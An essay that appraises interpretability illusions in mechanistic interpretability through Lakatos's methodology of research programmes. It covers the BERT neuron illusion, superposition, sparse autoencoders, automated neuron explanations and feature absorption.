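# Interpretability illusions as anomalies for mechanistic interpretability: a Lakatosian appraisal

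## Lakatos's account of anomalies, and what mechanistic interpretability claims

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what trained neural networks do by finding the internal parts and algorithms that produce their behaviour, though they disagree about how much the word "mechanistic" covers. A neural network is a program that depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program performs well. Nobody writes down the resulting algorithm, so the people who train a network can usually say how well it performs but not how it does so. To find out, researchers look for parts of the network that respond to recognisable things, trace the connections between those parts, and alter internal values to see what changes.

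An interpretability illusion is an explanation of a network that passes the usual test but misdescribes how the network works. Researchers have reported several kinds since 2021. Some neurons that seemed to have one meaning turned out to have others. Some circuits that appeared to account for a behaviour failed stricter tests. Some experiments that seemed to locate information inside a network may have created the effect they measured. Researchers responded with new controls, rules of evidence and theories, and it is not obvious how to judge these responses. Philosophers of science have long discussed the same problem in older sciences. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, made one of the best-known proposals.

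### Why one failed test does not refute a theory

Karl Popper, whose department Lakatos joined in 1960, put refutation at the centre of his account of science. On his account, a scientific theory rules out certain observations, and scientists should give the theory up once they make one of them, because a theory that implies something false is itself false.

The difficulty is that theories rarely imply observations on their own. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation do not fix where a planet will appear tonight. To get a prediction, an astronomer has to add the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies concerned, and has to assume that no other body matters and that the telescope is reliable. Write H for the laws and A for everything the astronomer adds. The test then has this form:

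1. If H and A are both true, observation O will occur.
2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore H and A are not both true.

This argument does not show that H in particular is false. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that when a prediction fails, logic alone does not determine what scientists should change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imre Lakatos* (2016) connects this point with Lakatos's method.

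Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, extended the point to instruments. In his example, astronomers at Jodrell Bank, a British radio observatory, measure the positions of satellites circling a distant radio star, and the positions contradict the best theory of gravitation. The astronomers derived these positions using a theory of radio optics, which is unrelated to gravitation and which they take for granted during the test. They have the same logical right to reject the radio optics as to reject the theory of gravitation. Lakatos advised them to try replacing one theory, then the other, then possibly both, and to keep whichever combination brings the biggest gain in confirmed predictions.

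Lakatos took a real case from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, in units of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine, at about 35.5, did not fit, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. But his conclusion also depended on the theory that the purification procedures of the day produced pure elements. Prout's followers doubted this and kept looking for better ways to separate substances. In the 1880s William Crookes proposed bold but false new theories of separation. The mistake was found only after 1910, when Ernest Rutherford's school established that two pure elements can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still be separable by physical means. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of such elements, now called isotopes, so Stas had accurately weighed a mixture that he took to be a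 pure element.

Lakatos distinguishes refuting a theory from rejecting it. A refutation shows that something in a body of assumptions has to change, but not what, and a theory with known counterexamples may still be the best one available. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, pointed out that Newton's theory could not properly explain the moon's motion when Newton published it, and that physicists knew this. Scientists call a result that conflicts with what their theory led them to expect an anomaly. They invent a hypothesis to deal with it, or they leave it alone and work on something else. If they dropped every theory with an anomaly, there would be no theories left, but if they may always explain anomalies away, no theory is ever at risk of rejection. Lakatos needed a way to tell reasonable persistence from unreasonable persistence.

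### Research programmes and two planets

Lakatos's solution was to judge a whole series of theories as it develops. He called the series, along with the commitments that unite it, a research programme. Its hard core consists of the claims that researchers agree not to give up when a test fails, which for Newtonians were the laws of motion and gravitation. Researchers instead change the protective belt, a set of auxiliary assumptions around the core that includes assumptions about instruments. The programme also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for which problems to take up next and how to develop the belt.

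The plan matters because it frees researchers from having to deal with anomalies in the order they turn up. On Lakatos's telling, Newton began with one point-like planet moving round a fixed, point-like sun. This model broke his own third law, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both orbit their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, gave the bodies size, set them spinning, and included the planets' pull on one another. No anomaly forced the early steps. Newton knew that each model was false and knew roughly what should replace it.

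Lakatos then appraised the series by what each change added. A series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts facts that its predecessor did not, and empirically progressive if observation confirms some of those predictions. He required theoretical progress at every step but empirical progress only intermittently, because confirmation can take decades. A programme degenerates when its theories only accommodate what others have already found, or when their new predictions keep failing. The verdict is a matter of degree and can change, since a degenerating programme may recover.

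Two planets illustrate the difference. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was deviating from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's laws and gave up an assumption in the protective belt, that the known bodies were the only ones pulling on Uranus. Each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviations. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, looked where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune within about one degree of the predicted position.

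Mercury's orbit was also an anomaly for Newton's theory. Its perihelion, the point nearest the sun, advances faster than the pull of the known planets can explain, by about 43 seconds of arc per century on the modern figure. In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same solution, proposing an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades. Several people reported seeing it, but none of the sightings was confirmed. Astronomers did not abandon Newton's theory over this, and Lakatos thought they were right. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy without an extra planet.

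Both of Le Verrier's proposals were theoretically progressive, since each predicted a body that nobody had yet identified, in a stated region of the sky. Only the first was also empirically progressive. He drew both from the same plan, and an astronomer in 1860 could not have told from the form of the Vulcan hypothesis that it would fail.

The Mercury case also led Lakatos to revise his idea of a new fact. At first he required that the fact be unknown beforehand. Astronomers had known about Mercury's perihelion for more than half a century when Einstein explained it, so by that standard the explanation could not count in Einstein's favour, which seems wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos accepted his co-author Elie Zahar's amendment that a known fact can count as a new prediction if the core of the programme was not devised to explain it. Einstein had been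 working on other problems, and the result about Mercury was a by-product.

### Three senses of "ad hoc"

Scientists use "ad hoc" as a reproach for changes whose only purpose is to save a theory. In essays of 1970 and 1971 Lakatos separated three faults that the phrase can cover:

- The change predicts nothing that the earlier theory did not already predict.
- The change makes new predictions, but observation confirms none of them. Vulcan ended up here.
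- The change makes new predictions, some of them perhaps correct, but it does not follow from the programme's positive heuristic.

The third fault is the least obvious, so an imaginary case may help. Suppose an astronomer in 1840 had given up looking for causes and fitted a wave-shaped correction to the past errors in the tables for Uranus. If the errors had continued in the same pattern, the corrected tables would have predicted the next year's positions better than Newton's theory did, and observation would have confirmed them. The correction would have avoided the first two faults, but it would have had nothing to do with a plan to explain the motions of the planets by bodies that attract one another, and it would have given nobody a reason to look for Neptune.

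This is the exact form of the worry about piecemeal repair. When an explanation fails, researchers may respond with a rule, such as always running a certain control or never relying on a certain kind of example. The rule may be a good one. It may reveal further mistakes that nobody had noticed, in which case it has in a sense made a successful prediction. But a field could collect useful rules like this for years and learn little about its subject from the failures that prompted them. If the rule follows from an idea about how the subject works, however, that idea could have led somebody to expect the failure. One has to know a programme's plan before one can say that a change does not belong to it. Lakatos described such plans as only partly articulated, so a charge of this third kind always rests on somebody's reconstruction, which members of the programme may reject.

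### What one can do with a counterexample

Before he wrote about physics, Lakatos studied the same behaviour among mathematicians. *Proofs and Refutations*, published as a series of articles in 1963–64 and as a book in 1976, is a dialogue between a teacher and some very advanced students. They discuss Leonhard Euler's conjecture that in any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is two, or V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof from Augustin-Louis Cauchy, in which one removes a face, stretches the remaining surface flat, cuts it into triangles, and takes the triangles away one at a time while keeping track of V − E + F.

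A student then produces a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. Counting both surfaces gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another student wants to scrap the conjecture at once, but the class considers several ways of keeping it.

The first is to redefine the terms. A defender of the theorem can insist that a polyhedron has a single connected surface, so the hollow cube never was one. Lakatos called this monster-barring. The problem is that it always works. The defender can narrow the definition again for each awkward solid, until a polyhedron is by definition a solid for which V − E + F = 2 and the theorem is uninformative.

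A more candid defender admits that the hollow cube is a polyhedron and lists it as an exception, or restricts the formula to a class of solids where it seems to hold. Lakatos called this exception-barring. It doesn't explain why the formula fails for the exceptions or establish whether the list is complete.

Monster-adjustment reinterprets an object so that it is no longer a counterexample. For example, one solid can be seen as having twelve faces, each a five-pointed star, that pass through one another. Counted that way, it gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. A defender can instead interpret its surface as sixty triangles, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.

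Finally, one can ask which step of the proof the counterexample breaks. The hollow cube breaks the stretching step, because removing a face from one surface leaves the other whole. The proof had assumed, without stating it, that every polyhedron will lie flat once it has lost a face. In lemma-incorporation, one writes this assumption, or lemma, into the theorem as a condition. The theorem then covers fewer solids, but there is a reason for the restriction. The method can also open new questions. A ban on solids with tunnels, for instance, would exclude a cube with a square hole drilled through it and two ring-shaped faces, for which 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 and the formula holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a hint of a deeper problem, which is to find the relation between V, E and F for all polyhedra.

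Lakatos softened his view of exceptions a little when he turned to physics. He allowed scientists to set anomalies aside as exceptions, provided they still regarded them as genuine problems.

A counterexample can also refute one step of a proof without refuting the conclusion. Lakatos called such counterexamples local but not global. They most resemble interpretability illusions, in which an explanation correctly predicts a network's output but misdescribes how the network produces it.

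### Transformers, and how researchers intervene on them

Most of the disputed explanations concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, a much-studied language model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers per token. Each token's initial vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at that token's position that every later part of the network can read from and add to.

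GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each does its work in two stages. In the first, attention heads, of which each layer has twelve, carry information from one position to another. A head calculates how much weight to give to each token up to and including the current one, forms a weighted mixture of information from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. In the second stage an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") processes each position separately. Its units are neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, and adds its result back with weights of its own. If x is the residual stream at one position, h₁ to h₁₂ are the outputs of the heads, and W_in and W_out are tables of weights, then one layer does the following, apart from some rescaling and constant terms:

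x ← x + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₂

x ← x + W_out σ(W_in x)

After the last layer, the network converts x at the final position into a score for each possible next token. An activation is any internal value the network computes on a particular input, such as the output of one neuron or the whole vector x. Because each head and MLP layer only adds to the stream, researchers can ask what each one contributed.

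A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Researchers often take it to be a direction in activation space, the space of all possible activation vectors. If v is the unit vector in that direction, the dot product v · x measures how strongly the feature is present in an activation vector x. A single neuron is the special case in which v points along one axis. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim performs a given task.

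Researchers can test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs, and then checking whether performance on the task drops. The choice of replacement can affect the result. If the component never outputs zero in ordinary use, some of the drop may come from the unusual value rather than from the loss of information.

Activation patching replaces a value with one from another run of the same network. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". An experimenter proceeds like this:

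1. Run the network on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but at one chosen place, say the output of a particular head at a particular token, overwrite the activation with the stored one.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

A common measure of the patch's effect is (m_patched − m_Colosseum) / (m_Eiffel − m_Colosseum), where m is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". It is 0 if the patch left m unchanged and 1 if the patch brought m to its value on the Eiffel prompt. A large effect is evidence that the patched location carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. An experimenter can patch a whole layer, a single head, or only the part of an activation that lies in a subspace spanned by a chosen set of directions.

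### A proposed hard core and protective belt

In *Zoom In*, an early statement of the programme, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a different type of network, the image classifier InceptionV1, and made three claims that they called speculative. The first was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second was that weights connect features into circuits. The third, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. They added that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. They modelled their claims on three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which proved badly wrong, and they saw value in stating a strong position that might turn out to be false.

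On a Lakatosian reading, the hard core of mechanistic interpretability is the claim that trained networks contain features and circuits that people can find and understand. The protective belt contains the assumptions that link a method's output to those features and circuits. This reading is a reconstruction that Olah and colleagues did not propose. They discussed Thomas Kuhn instead, and compared interpretability to what he described as a field without a paradigm, where researchers have not agreed on what to study or how to evaluate results.

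Their essay nevertheless supports the reading in several places. They wrote that, unlike the failure of the first two claims, the failure of universality "wouldn't be completely fatal" to circuits research. This comes close to saying that the research cannot do without the first two claims. They also offered the claims partly as guidance on useful ways to understand networks, and a hard core likewise serves as both a set of claims and a guide to research.

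Olah and colleagues also had to deal with an anomaly. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, conflict with the simplest version of the first claim, in which every neuron stands for one feature. Olah and colleagues called them a major challenge but did not conclude that networks lack understandable features. They held that a feature need not sit in a single neuron, and they proposed superposition as an explanation. In superposition, a network spreads a feature over many neurons and so fits in more features than it has neurons, which works as long as the features seldom occur together. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. As a Newtonian would, Olah and colleagues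 kept the core and gave up the assumption about single neurons.

These researchers wanted their claims to be falsifiable, which may seem at odds with a core that members protect by agreement. They argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. But a failed prediction would only count against the proposed account of that circuit. The claim that there are circuits to understand would survive, much as the law of gravitation survives a wrongly predicted orbit for an unseen planet. A more serious objection is that too few people may have shared the commitment in 2020 for it to be the core of a research programme. Distill, the online journal that published the essay, described the series it belonged to as early-stage exploratory research. The evidence for or against treating the commitment as a core is how researchers responded later, when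 explanations failed.

The belt is easier to make out, because every method needs an assumption to get from what researchers observe to what they conclude. Three such assumptions bear on the illusions:

| What researchers do | What they observe | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly | The inputs share a theme | The theme also describes the neuron's weaker responses and its responses to other kinds of text or image |
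| Ablate everything outside a proposed circuit | The remaining parts still perform the task | The circuit performs the task in the same way as the whole network |
| Patch an activation along one direction | The output changes as they expected | The network itself uses that direction when nobody intervenes |

Researchers can rely on several such assumptions at once. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. They computed images that activate the neurons most, looked at the natural images that do so, drew artificial curves, and rotated images to see the response pass from one neuron to the next. They also examined the weights that build the detectors, checked which later features use them, and wrote a replacement by hand that largely mimicked the originals. They still allowed that something other than curves might occasionally activate the neurons.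 For a neuron that seemed to detect dog heads, they considered the first two kinds of evidence quite strong on their own.

An interpretability illusion first contradicts an assumption in the protective belt. Prout's case suggests that instruments and theories cannot be sharply separated, since chemists could not correct their method of purification without changing their idea of an element. This weakens the objection that an illusion counts only against an instrument and not against a theory.

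The positive heuristic is the hardest part to reconstruct. In general, it moves from small structures to large ones. Olah and colleagues wanted to build up a solid stock of well-understood circuits first, which they expected would help them study motifs, patterns that recur in many circuits. Later articles in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on transformers that continues this work, express the same hope of finding larger-scale structure once the low-level foundation is secure. This plan is less specific than Newton's. He knew how each of his models was false, so he could foresee many of his anomalies. The idea of superposition gave interpretability researchers similar guidance for single neurons, because it led them to expect neurons with mixed meanings and to look for better directions as the remedy. The 2020 essay offered no such guidance for ablation or patching.

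If this reconstruction is roughly right, three questions can be put to each response that researchers made to an illusion.

1. Did the response explain the failure? An explanation identifies the assumption that broke and gives a reason, drawn from an account of features and circuits, why it broke there. A rule that only forbids the offending case is closer to exception-barring, however sensible it may be.
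2. Did it predict something new? The prediction may concern another network, another method or a failure that nobody had looked for. By Zahar's amendment an old result can count as well, if nobody designed the response to fit it.
3. Was the prediction confirmed? For the Vulcan hypothesis the first two answers in 1859 would have been yes, and it took decades of empty searches to settle the third.

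## 2021–2023: Neurons that seemed to have one meaning

### Labelling a neuron from its strongest examples

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron does by reading the inputs that activate it most. They run a large collection of texts through the network, record the neuron's activation on each one, and read the ten or twenty texts with the highest activations. If most of these describe sports injuries, they label the neuron a sports-injury neuron. The method takes little effort and requires no theory of the network, and researchers had got good results with it on image classifiers before they applied it to language models.

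However, the label is accurate only if the theme also holds for the neuron's weaker responses and for other collections of text. The method also shows only texts that activated the neuron, so the top ten can look the same even if the neuron doesn't activate on half of all sentences about sports injuries.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the choice of collection. BERT is a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. Its attention heads can read both earlier and later words, so the vector at a special marker before the first word can gather information about the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this vector from the last layer as BERT's summary of a sentence. It contains 768 numbers, and they called each one a neuron. Strictly, these are coordinates of the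 layer's output, not the MLP units described earlier.

They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model: questions from the website Quora (164,246), Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset (58,645), a random sample of Wikipedia (203,736) and online novels (198,085). The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of particular songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event. In the novels, the top sentences described a character taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who had looked at only one of these collections would have found a convincing label for the neuron.

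To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not how the researchers had chosen the sentences. A pattern could be any property that at least three sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

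| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns often changed with the collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, but they did not report what share of neurons changed meaning. The average is a rough guide because the sample was small, with five to eight neuron sets from each collection.

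At least as important, the top sentences for a neuron had no more in common than those for a random direction. If BERT used single neurons to represent concepts, one would expect the neuron's sentences to have more in common. A theme among a neuron's top ten sentences therefore gave no reason to think that BERT used that neuron for anything in particular.

### Why the patterns appeared

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. The first is that the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along a direction in one collection are therefore far from those furthest along it in another.

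This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the patterns themselves to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along a direction are often one another's neighbours, so they share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. To test this, they compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each of those sentences to its nearest neighbours. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both figures are low on a scale from 0 to 1.

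The third cause is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6.

The researchers then distinguished three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes steadily more common, wherever in the space one starts.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one collection occupies.
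- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own.

They looked for directions of the first two kinds by dividing each collection into five bands of activation and counting words in each band. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four collections, though this is still far more than chance would produce. Many of these pairs involved very common words, such as "can", "is" and "she". BERT therefore seems to have some global directions, but most regularities in one collection did not carry over to the others. Top examples are also a poor way to find global directions, because ten sentences that share one concept usually share others.

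An invented example shows how the choice of text collection can mislead. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 1.0 on sentences about baking bread, about 0.8 on sentences about prison terms, and close to 0 on everything else. One collection contains 1,000 sentences from a cooking forum, with 40 about baking bread and none about prison terms. The other contains 1,000 sentences from court reports, with 40 about prison terms and none about baking bread.

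| Collection | Top ten sentences | Activation | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking forum | All about bread | About 1.0 | Bread |
| Court reports | All about prison terms | About 0.8 | Prison terms |
| Both combined | All about bread | About 1.0 | Bread |

The last row shows that using more varied text is not enough. In the combined collection, the prison sentences rank from 41st to 80th, so someone who reads only the top ten misses them. The researcher has to compare the collections separately or read further down the list.

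This invented neuron stands for both bread and prison terms. On Bolukbasi and colleagues' account, a neuron that appears to stand for both may stand for neither, and these may just be the topics of whichever clusters lie furthest out in that neuron's direction.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Olah and colleagues proposed superposition a year before the BERT result, so it cannot have been a response to that result. Later work on sparse autoencoders also started from the older problem of polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) opened with the cat-and-car neuron from InceptionV1 and added one from a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) likewise named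 polysemanticity as the obstacle and superposition as one hypothesised cause.

Bricken and colleagues built on their group's 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition*, which showed that superposition can arise in training if the features useful to a network are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Superposition is possible because a 512-dimensional space, which has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features that use these extra directions interfere with one another, but only slightly if few are present at once.

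If this is right, one should be able to recover the features by looking for a large set of directions of which only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder does this. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. Its units are called latents or, more loosely, features. "Latent" is the safer word, since a latent may or may not match a feature that the network uses. Each latent i has a direction dᵢ of length one and an activation fᵢ(x), and the autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector x from them:

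x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₙ(x) dₙ

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The autoencoder learns the numbers and vectors b, cᵢ and wᵢ, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ(f₁(x) + … + fₙ(x)). The penalty tends to keep most latents at zero, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The autoencoders ranged in size from 512 to 131,072 latents, and the team concentrated on one with 4,096.

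The theory implied several things about these latents that would be surprising if the autoencoder were just another way of grouping texts. The latents should be easier to interpret than neurons. They should affect the network's output in a way that fits their labels, even though the autoencoder is not trained on that output. Similar latents should also appear in a second network trained from a different random start.

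The evidence supported all three. One author rated samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median sample from a latent scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. One latent responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Removing this latent made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron had the same function. The second network had a latent whose activations correlated with those of the Arabic latent at 0.91.

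This success had limits. The ratings came from one person on the team, and latents matched their labels less consistently when weakly active. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, only 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction remained. They also found that superposition cannot be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Consider a single on–off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time and each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings even though there is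 no superposition.

Judged by Lakatos's three questions, superposition did well on polysemantic neurons. It explained why they occur, predicted that better directions exist, and led to a method that found some. It explained the BERT result less fully. Someone who believed in superposition in 2020 could have expected a neuron's top examples to change from one text collection to the next, because different collections contain different features. By Zahar's amendment this counts in the theory's favour, since nobody designed the theory to explain BERT. But superposition does not explain why similar sentences form clusters, or how much of a pattern comes from the cluster and how much from the direction. A direct test would be to train a sparse autoencoder on BERT's last layer and check whether the labels of its latents still fit when the text collection changes. Bricken and colleagues' experiments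 on a one-layer model do not settle this.

### Better ways to check a label

Other responses changed how researchers assign and check labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended using several datasets because each one covers only part of the activation space. This explanation gives grounds for expecting failures in particular places, and they suggested looking for similar illusions in other models, in earlier layers and in images. Their informal look at layers 2 and 7 supported that expectation. Because the explanation led to a prediction, though a loose one, the recommendation was more than exception-barring.

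Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their group's earlier work had relied too much on the examples that activated a neuron most strongly, and that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning until one looks at weaker activations. Their rater therefore saw examples from eleven evenly spaced levels of activation. The Arabic latent shows why this matters, since Arabic script accounted for 98% of the tokens on which it was strongly active but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. Sampling across levels follows from the theory, because if a neuron takes part in several features, some will activate it more weakly than others.

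Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried to replace the human reader with a language model and to give each label a score:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. Using only the explanation, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activations on other passages.
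3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2. Most scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the explanation accounted for most of what the neuron did on the examples that activated it most strongly. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation.

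Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they generated sentences containing words that fit the explanation and searched for text that activated the neuron. On average, only 64% of the strings that fit the explanation activated the neuron, and the explanation covered 50% of the strings that activated it. For example, a neuron that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence and activated on "Philadelphia" in another.

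They also worked out how the original score could miss such errors. It used ten passages, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose GPT-4 explains a neuron as responding to "2000" and "2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". The five strong passages will all contain "2000" and fit the explanation, so the test can reveal the mistake only if at least one of the five random passages contains "2001". If p is the share of passages that contain "2001", the probability of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p for small p. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test would reveal the mistake about once in 200 runs.

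A neuron may be active when a concept is present without the network using it to represent that concept, so Huang and colleagues' second test used activation patching. If certain neurons represent years, then copying their values from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. On most tasks, patching neurons selected using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as patching random neurons. Neurons for numbers did better than random, but worse than neurons the researchers had chosen by directly comparing activations with the concept. They found no task on which a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

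Poor labels could produce this result, and so could good labels for neurons that each carry only a small part of a concept. Neurons chosen by direct comparison did succeed, which suggests that the labels were at least part of the problem, but the effect still required hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues doubted that single neurons are the right unit of analysis, and superposition would also lead us to expect that they aren't.

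Their response to the illusion is strongest on the second and third questions. Their new tests exposed errors in explanations that had passed the old one. They also explained a failure, but only that of a scoring method, and they did so using probability rather than an account of how networks represent things. A researcher who rejected features altogether could adopt both new tests unchanged.

### Latents that fail to fire

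Researchers usually label latents as they had labelled neurons, by reading the texts that activate them. This would be fairly safe if latents matched features exactly, but *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a failure that no list of activating texts can reveal.

Researchers studied how language models represent the first letter of a word. In one autoencoder, trained on layer 3 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, a latent seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short". The model still represented the initial S of "short", since it could spell the word and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could detect the letter. A different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", carried this information. Its direction pointed towards "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main latent's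 did, but it was about five times as active. Ablating this latent impaired the model's ability to identify the first letter. When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, the ablation had no significant effect. They used the term "feature absorption" for cases like this, where a more specific latent carries information that the general latent seemed to represent.

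The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two features at right angles, each with strength 1. If each has its own latent, the word "short" activates both, and their activations add up to 2. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, a single activation of √2 ≈ 1.41 reconstructs the same vector, so the penalty is smaller when the "starts with S" latent is inactive on this word. This works because "short" always starts with S. If the "short" feature sometimes occurred without the "starts with S" feature, the combined direction would reconstruct those cases wrongly.

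Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature appeared only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present. They then found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma 2 2B and a smaller number trained on Llama and Qwen models. Absorption was more frequent in autoencoders with more latents and in those that allowed fewer latents to be active at once. They said that absorption creates an interpretability illusion.

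Bricken and colleagues had noticed a similar gap in 2023. Their Arabic latent missed some instances of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic latent was active on exactly those instances. They took this as a sign that several latents together represented Arabic. The theory of superposition had not led anyone to predict absorption, but Chanin and colleagues could explain it once they looked at what the penalty rewards. In Lakatos's terms, they kept the hard core, because their argument assumes that networks contain features, and gave up an assumption in the protective belt, that a sparse autoencoder will recover those features if they are linear and sparse. This is close to lemma-incorporation, because they identified which step fails and showed that it fails when one feature implies another.

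The explanation also matters beyond spelling, because many concepts imply a more general one, as pig implies mammal and algebra implies mathematics. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, made absorption a standard measure and extended it to cases where the general latent still activates but more weakly, or where several latents share the absorbed feature. But the measure still relies on first letters.

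Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, examined latents of all kinds. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones, without showing it a label. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. Of 1,347 latents that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Poor imitations do not seem to explain the failures, because human judges could not distinguish 79% of the non-activating texts from the originals, compared with 83% of the activating ones.

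So most latents with good labels did respond where they should. But the 6% may be an underestimate, because Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that often stopped responding when the original texts were shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the largest autoencoders.

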